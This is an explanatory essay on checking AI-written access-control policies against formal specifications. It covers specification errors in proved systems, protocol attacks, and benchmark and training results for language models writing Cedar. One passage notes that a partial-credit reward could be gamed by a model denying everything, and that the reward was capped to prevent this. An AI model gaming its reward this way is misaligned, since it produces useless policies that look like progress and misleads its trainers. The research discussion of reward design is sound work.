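In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, which resembles a ceiling, and wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter, which resembles a floor. The turnstile's computer can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries. The engineers therefore rely on two facts about the turnstile to prevent unpaid entries: visitors must push the barrier to enter, and they cannot push it while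 it is locked.

The second requirement cannot be met as stated, since a police cordon could keep out a visitor who has paid. Jackson and Zave weaken it to require only that the machine itself not prevent entry. The zoo also doesn't want to require a new coin just before each entry, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class first. An engineer could easily have built a turnstile that took one coin and admitted one visitor at a time, and no analysis of its program would have revealed the problem with school groups.

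### Proof as relative consistency

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had already drawn a harsher conclusion about proofs of computer programs in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He begins with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not anticipated. The system had not been proved correct, but Smith sees no reason to believe that a specification and a proof would have revealed the problem.

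A smaller example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds a requirement that neither factor be 1, but the next version could still return −1 and −14. Smith argues that such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and that computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

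Ceiling checks fit that description. If policy B fails the business-hours ceiling, the solver has proved that the policy and the ceiling conflict, but either could be wrong. Nancy Leveson makes the same point in a much later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

Smith also argues that there is no theory of how a model relates to the world, and concludes that proofs about automatic missile-launch systems should not make anyone feel safer. Ladkin calls Smith's conclusion about verification "drastic". The conclusion applies less strongly to payments than to missile warnings. Smith expects models to work best where objects and relationships are regular and defined in advance, as in warehouse inventories, and invoice records are similar.

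Smith still considers such proofs useful, because attempting one forces people to state their assumptions and often reveals mistakes. The same can happen with policies. For example, someone writing a ceiling for payments must decide whether the network exception covers nights.

### How intent gets lost

Single words are often ambiguous. Jackson (1997) observes in *The meaning of requirements* that "payment" can mean different things to different people, or to the same person at different times. Sentence structure can also mislead. Slides from a University of Washington computer science course compare two signs at an airport escalator, "Shoes must be worn" and "Dogs must be carried". The signs have the same grammar, but the first applies to every passenger and the second only to those with dogs. A translation that read the second sign like the first would require every passenger to carry a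 dog.

The finance department may or may not count staff who connect from home through the company's VPN as being on the "corporate network". Policy A is worded the same either way, because the application sets the value of `onCorporateNetwork`. Even a perfect comparison of the English sentence with the Cedar code would miss a mismatch between what the department meant and how the application sets that value.

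Other mistakes concern cases that nobody mentioned. Under policy A, a finance manager can create an invoice and then pay it from the office during the day without anyone else's approval. The schema records who created each invoice, but the original sentence does not address this case.

It is hard to tell when a list of requirements is complete. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, discusses three criteria from an IEEE standard. Meyer dismisses one, that the document includes "all requirements", as circular. The one Meyer finds interesting requires a defined response to every class of input in every situation. The Cedar engine already answers every request with "allow" or "deny", so any policy meets this criterion for access decisions. But a decision the author intended looks the same as one that follows by accident from the wording. Smith makes a similar point about a refrigerator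 contract, which might specify temperature, power, price and volume without ruling out a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door.

Sometimes the schema cannot express a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can do this without new equipment. A company might want to pay only for goods that have arrived, but have no delivery attribute in its schema. An AI author that invented one would get a validation error. If it used the approval status instead, the policy would pass validation, even though managers can approve an invoice before the goods arrive.

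People may also not have decided what they want. Smith describes a chain that begins with citizens who want peace and a president who takes this to require a strong defence, and ends with a technician writing a program to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Smith asks whose intent determines whether the program is correct. In the finance department, the treasurer might want urgent bills paid at night while the head of audit wants no payments then. Until they settle this, the company has no single intent for a policy to match. A solver can show them the midnight payment as a concrete case, but they have to decide whether to allow it.

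### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, argue that AI policy writing faces a dilemma they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If a user provides a complete and unambiguous formal specification, existing tools can compile it into a policy with formal guarantees, and a language model is largely unnecessary. If the user provides ordinary language, the model has to interpret it, and there is often nothing to verify that interpretation against. They instead test how well models understand existing policies, and they summarise what those policies allow.

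Researchers who study AI-written programs face the same difficulty. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls it the "intent-specification gap" and notes that a specification can pass a compiler's type checks and still express the wrong relation. *Intent Formalization* (2026) proposes evaluating whether specifications capture intent instead of whether the code passes its tests.

The first half of the dilemma is mostly right. A language model could still make a fully specified policy shorter or easier to read, with an equivalence check to catch mistakes, but it would not help decide who gets access. The second half overlooks users who can state some of their limits formally but not others. Vatsa and colleagues themselves describe the two situations as "opposite ends of a spectrum".

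Ceilings are partial specifications, but even one can exclude many policies. In the eight-case example, a specification that settles k cases leaves 2⁸⁻ᵏ permit sets. The business-hours ceiling leaves the 16 counted earlier, while the generic checks leave 254. This ceiling takes one condition to write, and a finance director who cannot read Cedar can review it by deciding whether a manager may ever pay a bill at night. Long before a company has worked out the rest of its access rules, it can also be sure that strangers should never read its payroll.

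Vatsa and Eiers have since taken this middle course in their study with Zhou and colleagues, which checks policies against ceilings and floors. The paradox therefore applies to a guarantee that a policy matches everything its author meant, but a solver can still guarantee that an AI-written policy respects a particular limit. The value of that guarantee depends on someone having thought of the limit and stated it correctly. If the policy and the ceiling both contain the same misreading of "unless", the policy will pass the check despite the error.

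Making a specification more complete can also lock in a mistake. The five-check plan for payments determines the permit set exactly, and its on-network floor requires the policy to let managers pay any invoice from the office during business hours, including one they created. If an auditor notices the problem and adds a rule that forbids such payments, the improved policy will fail the plan. It would pass if the business-hours ceiling were the only check, because the ceiling leaves open whether managers may pay their own invoices.

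## Proved systems that failed because the specification was wrong

Experts have put years of work into security protocols and replicated databases, far more than a finance department is likely to put into its payment rules, but the specifications for these systems have contained serious mistakes. A proof can be correct in every step and still mislead people if the property is too weak, the model leaves out something important, or an assumption is false.

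### An attacker with an account

In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, that was supposed to let two users of a network confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, which allows anyone to encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice to decrypt it. Each user also makes up a nonce, a random number for a single run of the protocol. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

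```
1. Alice -> Bob    [only Bob can read]    Alice's nonce, "Alice"
2. Bob -> Alice    [only Alice can read]  Alice's nonce, Bob's nonce
3. Alice -> Bob    [only Bob can read]    Bob's nonce
```

When Alice gets her nonce back in message 2, she knows that Bob has taken part, because only Bob could have read message 1. Message 3 should give Bob the same assurance about Alice.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, analysed the protocol in a formal logic of beliefs. One of its rules is roughly that if only you and Joe know a secret, any encrypted message you receive containing that secret comes from Joe. They derived that by the end of the exchange, Alice and Bob each hold a secret number and believe the other accepts that only the two of them know it. They also found a weakness in the protocol, which is that Alice and Bob have to assume the public keys they receive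 are current, although an attacker could replay an old message containing a key that has since been compromised.

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, described a different weakness, which a legitimate user of the network can exploit. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary session with Charlie, who is dishonest:

```
Alice -> Charlie           [only Charlie]  Alice's nonce, "Alice"
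Charlie, as Alice -> Bob   [only Bob]      Alice's nonce, "Alice"
Bob -> Alice, via Charlie  [only Alice]    Alice's nonce, Bob's nonce
Alice -> Charlie           [only Charlie]  Bob's nonce
Charlie, as Alice -> Bob   [only Bob]      Bob's nonce
```

Charlie intercepts Bob's reply but cannot decrypt it, so he forwards it to Alice. She is expecting a message of this form from Charlie, so she decrypts it and sends Bob's nonce back to Charlie, who uses it to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can use the two nonces to order a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to message 2. Alice would then reject the forwarded message because she would expect Charlie's name.

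Burrows and colleagues had written that their logic did not deal with untrustworthy participants, so Lowe's attack falls outside what they claimed. This exclusion entered the proof before the analysis, when they rewrote each message as a formula for its meaning. The real message 3 contains only Bob's nonce, but its formula also contains Alice's belief that she shares her own nonce secretly with Bob. They justified the addition by arguing that Alice would not send the message unless she believed this. In the attack, Bob receives message 3 from Charlie, and Alice has no such belief about Bob.

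In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson treats the case as a disagreement about working assumptions, since the traditional threat model assumed that attackers were outsiders. BAN logic also ignored everything sent unencrypted, so it could "verify" a protocol that broadcast its secret key. Paulson considers that limit defensible because cryptanalysts already had ways to look for leaked secrets. But it would have misled anyone who took "verified" to mean "secure".

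Paulson's other example is a protocol for electronic contracts, in which a trusted third party, Clarence, keeps evidence that both sides took part. Alice can wait until Clarence has erased the records of one run and then reuse its session identifier. She ends up with evidence that Bob took part, but Bob can't get evidence that she did. A typical formal model would give Clarence unlimited storage, so the attack would not appear in it. The same simplification would be risky for AgentCore's temporal rules, which cannot look back more than 24 hours.

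### Two sound proofs for Wi-Fi

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point. Both sides use this handshake to compute a fresh encryption key from two nonces and a shared secret, such as the network password. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves that the protocol's parts, including the handshake, are correct. It shows that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Other researchers had proved that encryption methods of the kind WPA2 uses are secure, provided that no nonce is ever used twice with the same key (*Falling through the KRACKs*, 2017). According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), nobody found an attack on the handshake for over a decade, apart from guessing the password.

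Vanhoef then showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device repeat its nonces. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe the simplest version:

1. The laptop receives message 3, installs the key, sets its nonce to 0 and sends message 4 as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks message 4.
3. The access point concludes that message 3 was lost and sends it again.
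4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and sets the nonce back to 0.

The nonce normally goes up by one with each encrypted message, so after the reset the laptop reuses values it has already used. This is dangerous because the key and the nonce together determine a string of bits called the keystream. The laptop encrypts a message by comparing it with the keystream bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. Here are two four-bit messages encrypted with the same keystream:

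```
              first    second
message       1010     0011
keystream     0110     0110
transmitted   1100     0101
```

An attacker who can guess the first message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting between computers, compares 1010 with 1100 and gets the keystream 0110. Comparing the keystream with 0101 reveals the second message.

The attack was worse against Linux and Android 6.0 devices, which erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggests. The repeated message 3 then made them install an all-zero key.

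The attack does not contradict either proof. The attacker never learns the key that the handshake produced and cannot impersonate either side during the handshake. But the model of the handshake did not include how keys are installed, so the proof did not show that each key is installed only once. The encryption proofs assumed that nonces never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake guaranteed this. The failure can also happen without an attacker, because radio interference can destroy message 4.

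The first repairs relied on informal arguments. IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a countermeasure slightly different from the one Vanhoef and his co-author Piessens had suggested. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed both countermeasures. One attack combined handshake messages with messages for a power-saving sleep mode, which seems unrelated to security. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for formal models of the standard.

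Cremers and colleagues built such a model with the Tamarin prover, a program for analysing security protocols. The model includes the sleep mode and key installation, and it lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces, whereas earlier Tamarin models had usually treated encryption as perfect. Without countermeasures, the known attacks succeed in the model. With some of the later countermeasures, Tamarin proves that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. Reproducing the attacks was an important test, because if they had been impossible in the model, Tamarin would have certified the unrepaired protocol too.

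### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

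| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require servers to ignore repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A crashed prover counted as a successful proof |
| Interface to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that coordinate the servers. Those protocols are hard to get right, and even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. Three prototypes are a small sample, though, and the search may have missed some bugs.

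IronFleet's specification is the closest parallel to a weak ceiling or floor. Clients resend a request if they get no reply, and IronFleet's code detected these duplicates and did not execute them again. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection. On a payment server, the same change could cause a payment to be made twice.

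IronFleet's developers disputed that this was an error. They knew about the omission, understood the formal property differently, and pointed out that an application could remove duplicates itself. They added a code comment explaining the limit. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect this protection from such a library, and the proof could not show which side was right.

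Chapar's developers wrote the wrong condition in a test program. In their example, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program read the post and, if it said "Uploaded", fetched the photo. It then checked that the post was not empty, instead of the photo. The post was already known to say "Uploaded", so the check always passed, even if the photo was missing.

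A bug in IronFleet's build tool let every program pass verification, whatever its specification, including programs that asserted "false". The tool read the verifier's error count but stopped before a later line reporting that the prover had failed. Because a failed prover finds no errors, the tool treated the program as verified. The copy of the solver Z3 that came with IronFleet could not start, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. A company that checks policies automatically before deployment has to treat a missing answer as a failure to avoid the same mistake.

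The 11 interface bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' environment. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the data it requested, much as an attacker can inject text into a Cedar template. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang.

### Testing the specification

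Chapar's useless check is a kind of error that hardware engineers have studied for decades. They use model checkers, programs that test whether a design has a stated property in every state it can reach. A property passes vacuously when some part of it has no effect on the result. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that would still hold if they were made stricter.

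Suppose the finance department's schema also records a second approval, and somebody writes the check "every payment outside business hours has a second approval". For policy A, the solver looks for a violation:

> A AND NOT hours AND NOT second-approval

There is none, so policy A passes. A vacuity test replaces "second-approval" with "false", the strictest possible demand, and runs the check again:

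> A AND NOT hours AND NOT false

Again there is no solution, because policy A allows no payments outside business hours. The part about a second approval did not affect the result.

A property is vacuous in one of its parts if it still holds no matter what replaces that part. Trying every replacement is impossible, but if the part occurs only once, it is enough to try either "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy. Purandare and Somenzi credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient method for detecting vacuity in a restricted set of properties. Kupferman and Vardi later extended the method to more expressive properties.

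A vacuous pass often indicates a fault in the design, the model of its surroundings or the property itself, but somebody has to work out which. If the company wants no payments at night, the result for policy A is harmless. If it wants to allow them with a second approval, the result shows that policy A blocks payments it should allow. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, note that users consider some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless, and propose ranking them by importance.

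One requirement can also make another vacuous before anyone has built the system. If one rule forbids payments outside business hours, a second rule requiring extra approval for those payments has no effect, whatever the policy. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses this problem in specifications that have no system to check yet. Here, a solver could search for a payment outside business hours that the first rule permits and report that none exists. The finance department would then have to decide whether it had meant to write an exception.

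A vacuity test cannot find a missing requirement. IronFleet's specification would still have allowed duplicate operations even if every part of it had mattered to the proof. To find such gaps, engineers can remove part of the system and check it again against the same specification. If the system still passes, the specification does not cover the part they removed.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by changing conditions, blocking updates to data and deleting statements. It rediscovered IronFleet's gap, but the search could be slow. The tool made changes at random, and several had to fit together before the program would verify, so it needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function it was altering. The developers also had to choose which functions to test.

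Policies are much easier to damage systematically. The table below shows the results of removing one element at a time from policy A and checking each damaged version against three specifications: the business-hours ceiling alone, that ceiling plus the floor "managers can pay approved invoices during business hours", and the full plan of five checks.

| Removed from policy A | Ceiling alone | Ceiling and floor | Five checks |
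|---|---|---|---|
| "must be a finance manager" | missed | missed | caught |
| "must be in business hours" | caught | caught | caught |
| permission for approved invoices off the network | missed | caught | caught |
| the network exception | missed | missed | caught |
| the whole requirement "approved or on the network" | missed | missed | caught |

The ceiling alone catches one change in five, and the ceiling and floor together catch two in five. A company could use a table like this to decide which check to write next.

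A specification can catch every change and still be wrong. One that described the faulty policy B exactly would also catch every deletion that changed what policy B allows. Deletion tests also cannot reveal a protection that was never there. Vulnerable Wi-Fi devices had no rule against reinstalling a key, and the Needham–Schroeder protocol had no name in message 2, so there was nothing for such a test to remove.

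### How the errors came to light

Nobody found these errors by rechecking the original proofs. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) finds the attack using FDR, a program that compares a model of a system with a model of its required behaviour. It then uses FDR to show that the repaired protocol is secure in a small system, and proves that this implies security in systems of any size. The automated analysis was very effective, but Lowe first had to supply the assumption that the attacker could be a legitimate user.

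Vanhoef discovered the WPA2 attack by reading code. While finishing another paper, he was checking some claims about the operating system OpenBSD when he saw a line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. He knew that the access point could repeat message 3, so the question was a practical one. The formal model that could show the attack came three years later.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs by reading code and documentation, writing tests, and deliberately duplicating or reordering network messages. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the others and for bugs known from unverified systems. They found the build program's error by luck, when the broken copy of Z3 crashed and the program still reported success. Their finished test tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

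They also tested IronFleet's specification by combining it with the specification of a simple counter, and proved that the combination allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value. This result is easier to recognise as wrong than a missing clause in a long formal text. They recommend that people who did not write the specification develop such tests.

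## How often AI-written policies are valid but wrong

Zhou and colleagues constructed Policy B to show a mistake that is easy to miss. In September 2026 they measured how often language models make such mistakes. They gave two leading models 375 requirements, each with a schema, and asked for a policy that implements each one exactly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.87% of cases, but only 33.60% of its policies passed every check in their verification plans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time, but only 30.67% of its policies passed every check.

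### Building the test cases

The requirements come from CedarInstruct, a dataset that Zhou and colleagues built in four steps:

1. They described 44 domains by hand, such as invoice approval, and listed the roles, records and actions in each. A program then chose one to three actions in a domain and combined rules for them. One kind of rule is separation of duty, which might stop people from approving invoices they created. The program could add conditions such as a role, a threshold or a network.
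2. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, turned each list of rules into a requirement in plain English.
3. AutoCedar, also running on GPT-5.5, read the requirement and wrote a schema, a verification plan and a target policy.
4. Cedar's validator and solver-based checker tested the result. A scenario stayed in the dataset only if its target policy was valid and passed the whole plan.

This produced 5,800 scenarios, of which 4,974 govern a single action. A plan has 7.65 checks on average. About 54% of all checks are ceilings, 39% are floors and 7% are liveness checks. Zhou and colleagues used 4,386 scenarios for a first stage of training, 1,039 for a second stage and 375 for testing. No test requirement or plan appears in the training data, but the test cases come from the same 44 domains as the training data.

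### Most checks passed, most plans failed

A single mistake is enough to fail a plan. Policy B passes four of its five checks, or 80%, but still allows payments at midnight. Across all the test plans, Astra's policies passed 68.70% of the checks and Opus's passed 72.82%.

If a policy had an independent 70% chance of passing each check, it would pass all seven checks of a typical plan about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). The models' policies passed every check roughly four times as often because failures cluster, with several falling in the same policy and leaving others entirely correct. Astra's policies passed every check in 126 plans. The published averages imply that its other 241 valid policies passed about 58% of their checks.

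That is a low score, because a policy that denies everything would pass about 54% of the checks in the dataset by staying below every ceiling. The share of checks passed is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can write usable policies. For example, Opus passed more single checks than Astra but fewer whole plans.

Both models were more likely to allow too much than too little. Astra's policies failed 35.7% of the ceiling checks and 20.3% of the floor and liveness checks. Opus's policies failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

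### Training on the verifier's answers

Zhou and colleagues then trained two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B (about 9 and 27 billion parameters). In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce the target policies from the requirements and schemas. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own policies and the verifier graded them. The table includes RAISE-OC, the best of six methods for this second stage.

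| Model | Valid Cedar | Single checks passed | Whole plans passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 45.07% | 22.25% | 2.67% |
| after fine-tuning | 99.20% | 77.92% | 42.93% |
| after RAISE-OC | 99.20% | 79.34% | 46.93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 79.73% | 58.51% | 28.80% |
| after fine-tuning | 99.73% | 80.03% | 46.40% |
| after RAISE-OC | 99.73% | 80.83% | 48.00% |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning. The larger model seems mainly to have lacked fluency in Cedar, since even before training, 36.1% of its valid policies passed their plans, slightly more than Astra's 34.3%. Only 5.9% of the smaller model's valid policies passed before training, so it probably had to learn the reasoning as well as the language. Another round of fine-tuning on the same scenarios did not improve the results further.

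In the basic form of the second stage, the model writes eight policies for each requirement. A policy earns a reward of 1 if it passes the whole plan and 0 otherwise. Training makes policies that score above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that attempt. This happened about 39% of the time with the smaller model.

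RAISE-OC uses the verifier's explanations in these cases. It picks the checks that the failed policies broke most often, up to four, and adds to the prompt each check's description and a counterexample if the solver found one. The model then writes new policies with this hint. To earn the reward, a policy must pass every check in the plan, not just those in the hint. The final step updates the model as if it had seen only the original prompt, because it will have no hints in normal use. This update gives less weight to policies that the model would have been unlikely to write without the hint.

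With the smaller model, RAISE-OC solved 15 more test cases than fine-tuning alone, and with the larger one it solved six more. None of the other five methods gained more than 0.80 percentage points. Each method was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance, especially with the larger model.

The reward measures agreement with the plan, and how it is calculated affects the results. One of the other methods gave partial credit for the share of checks passed. A model could have earned much of this credit by denying everything, so Zhou and colleagues capped the reward for policies that failed every floor and liveness check, or every ceiling check. The larger model passed slightly more checks with partial credit than with RAISE-OC, but fewer plans.

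Rewarding only whole plans avoids that problem, but if AutoCedar misread a requirement, a policy that follows it correctly earns nothing.

Verifier feedback also helps after training. When the fine-tuned smaller model received descriptions of its failed checks, with counterexamples where available, and one chance to revise, its success rate rose from 42.93% to 64.00%. When the feedback was only that the policy had failed, the rate rose to 45.33%. Part of the larger gain may come from the descriptions themselves. The description "no payment outside business hours" helps a model correct a logical slip, but it also clarifies an ambiguous requirement. Either way, the feedback requires an existing plan to check the policy against.

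### What a failed plan means

A policy that fails its plan conflicts with one machine-written reading of the requirement. The meaning could have changed when GPT-5.5 turned the rules into English, and again when AutoCedar turned the English into checks. The target policy does not guard against such changes, because AutoCedar wrote it to pass the same plan. The printed payment requirement spells out the permitted and forbidden cases, but Zhou and colleagues clarified its wording for publication, so the original may have been more ambiguous.

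GPT-5.5's results suggest that how a model interprets the requirements affects its score. It wrote valid Cedar in only 82.93% of the test cases, far less often than Astra or Opus, but passed 38.13% of the plans, more than either. Among its valid policies, the success rate was about 46%. This is probably because GPT-5.5 tends to interpret requirements as it did when it helped build the plans. Zhou and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons because it helped build the dataset.

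The trained Qwen models have a similar advantage, because their training included thousands of target policies from the same pipeline, while Astra and Opus had no such examples. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can learn this task, but not that it is better than a frontier model at access control in general.

Some of the learning carried over to CedarBench, a separate set of 221 tasks with its own verification plans, where the trained models passed 43.44% and 52.49% of the plans. Before training, almost none of their policies for these tasks were valid, so much of this gain came from learning Cedar. GPT-5.5 also rewrote the CedarBench requirements for the test, and Zhou and colleagues did not run Astra or Opus on these tasks.

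A further experiment used 1,408 scenarios for a single imaginary organisation, in which employees read, share and approve documents. The fine-tuned smaller model initially solved 7.81% of that organisation's test cases. After training on 1,024 of its other scenarios, the model solved 94.92%. The schema and actions stayed the same, and only the combinations of rules were new. The model may have learned how this organisation's requirements are worded and how its plans interpret them, as well as how to combine the rules. A real company might benefit similarly from a thousand verified examples, but it would first have to produce them.

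Other tests give quite different rates. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies written directly by GPT-6-Luna matched independently compiled gold policies in 66% of cases. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), which covers a different policy standard, compares outputs with human-readable sentences as well as with reference annotations. The outputs matched the annotations exactly for 30–64% of sentences but were faithful to the sentence in 95.7% of 714 cases. An output that differs from the reference can therefore record the same rule in a different way or reflect another reasonable reading.

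Differences in wording can't explain the failures Zhou and colleagues report, because the solver compares only which requests the policies permit. Some failures may still come from different readings of the requirements, so the share of policies that a careful person would call wrong could be well below two thirds. The share could also be higher in practice, because most of the test requirements cover one action, while company policies are often longer and less orderly. *Reparo* (2026) finds that automatic repair makes 99–100% of generated policies valid, but the policies still agree less with separately generated tests as decisions combine more conditions.

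### Two studies of older models

In the study that introduced the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox, Vatsa and colleagues tested models from 2025 without using an outside requirement. They started with 580 policies in AWS's older policy language, made up of 41 policies from user forums and altered versions of them. Each test had three main steps:

1. A model explained a policy in plain English, in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it.
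2. The same model, in a fresh session, wrote a new policy from the explanation alone.
3. A solver checked whether the two policies were equivalent.

The study's summary gives success rates of 93.7% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 45.8% for other models, but these are the best results in each group. In the full results, models without reasoning range from 15.4% to 45.8%. Reasoning models are given two ranges, 86.4–93.7% and 36.0–93.7%. The narrower one evidently leaves out Claude, which the study singles out for poor equivalence. xAI's Grok 3 achieved the 93.7%.

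Even the high scores don't show that a model can interpret a company's requirements. The model writes its own instructions and can describe the policy clause by clause, so rebuilding the policy from them may be close to copying. The models did much worse when asked whether a policy would allow particular requests. Each policy came with ten requests it allowed and ten it denied, so guessing would give 50%. The reasoning models scored between 59.1% and 67.9%.

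The explanations also did little to reveal mistakes. Vatsa and colleagues had each model also explain the rebuilt policy, then measured how similar the two explanations were. All the reasoning models, including Claude, scored above 90%, but two nearly identical explanations can still differ in the one word that determines who gets access.

The 580 policies include many variants of the same originals, so a model that handled one forum policy well probably handled many of its variants well too. In a later comparison of 546 altered policies from the same collection with their originals, 126 were equivalent, differing only in wording.

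*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* reports an earlier experiment with GPT-4. The model received 100 lists of requests marked as allowed or denied and had to write a policy for each list. Every policy was syntactically correct, but on average the policies matched the marked decisions for only 83.82% of the listed requests.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because each list contained 30 to 150 allowed requests but only 5 to 20 denied ones. A policy that allowed everything would score 88% on a list with 90 allowed and 12 denied requests, which is near the middle of both ranges.

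GPT-4 also wrote policies from a software engineer's descriptions of 47 existing ones. When the descriptions were in loose, ordinary English, most of its policies were incomparable with the originals, meaning that each allowed something the other denied. Manual inspection showed that GPT-4's policies were too broad. Structured descriptions, such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/", led to more precise policies in most cases, but writing them requires already having decided most of what the policy should contain.

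GPT-4 and Grok 3 are now far behind the leading models, so neither study is a guide to current error rates. But both studies, like Zhou and colleagues', show that models learned to write valid policies well before they could reliably write correct ones.

### Recurring errors

In policy B, an exception lifts more restrictions than it should. There are many chances to make this mistake, since about 30% of the conditions added to rules in CedarInstruct are exceptions.

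Models also drop conditions altogether. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model translate 372 English access rules into Rego, using a single prompt for each. The translations often left out conditions such as "for their team" or "when assigned". The ownership condition was missing from 60% of the translations of rules that depended on who owns a resource, and the status condition was missing from 44% of those that depended on a status such as "approved". These groups may be small, since 60% could be three out of five and 44% could be four out of nine.

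A related mistake replaces a particular person with everyone in the same role. Suppose a hospital allows "the assigned nurse" to view a patient's chart. In Cedar, a model might write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"viewChart", resource)
when { principal.role == "nurse" };
```

This rule lets every nurse view every chart. If the schema records who is assigned to each patient, the correct condition is:

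```
when { resource.assignedNurse == principal };
```

A generic check would accept either rule.

When a rule prohibited something, 62.5% of the single-prompt translations were wrong. Many set the default answer to "deny" and added no rule to enforce the prohibition. Such a policy works on its own because it denies everything. But if somebody later adds a rule that lets all clinical staff edit records, nurses will be able to change prescriptions even though the original sentence prohibited it.

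Only 15.3% of the single-prompt translations passed all of Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's tests. One test checked style, so a policy could fail even if it made the right decisions. Their system, which first splits each sentence into parts such as subject, action and condition, reached 50.3%.

In an interview for SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Gupta describes two more errors. A model may substitute one action for another, for example by translating a restriction on deleting files into a restriction on a broader operation. It may also invent an attribute that the company's data does not contain. Cedar's validator catches invented attributes, but it cannot detect a wrong action if that action is also in the schema.

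Wildcards are another cause of excess access. Vatsa and colleagues give `project-*` as an example of a pattern that can be too wide. If a company uses it to open the folders `project-alpha` and `project-beta` to a contractor, the contractor also gets access to `project-payroll` and every project folder that anyone creates later.

Models make a similar mistake when they generalise from examples, which Vatsa and colleagues illustrate with storage for logs and backups. Suppose an administrator lists three requests that should succeed, all to read log files from 2026. A model may write a rule for `logs/*`, which also allows access to logs from every earlier year. Testing the rule on the three examples cannot reveal the problem, because a rule that is too broad still allows every request it should. The administrator would need an example request that the policy must deny, such as one for a log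 file from 2025.

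## When an AI also writes the specification

Few companies have a verification plan to check an AI-written policy against. AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, can write the plan from access rules in plain English. But if AutoCedar mistranslates a rule, a wrong policy can pass every check in the plan and a correct one can fail.

### From sentences to a plan

Vatsa and colleagues explain AutoCedar with the example of a musician who shares a new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, except those under embargo. Fans may stream tracks after release. The app should deny everything else. A language model turns these rules into a plan piece by piece, and a reviewer approves or rejects each piece. The reviewer can be a person or another language model, and in this example it was a language model.

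AutoCedar first splits the document into sentences and labels each one, so every later piece can cite its source. It then builds the schema, unless the application already has one. The model proposes one declaration at a time, such as a kind of user or an attribute of a track.

A serious mistake can enter at this stage. Here are two ways to express "is a band member":

```
principal.role == "band member"
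resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

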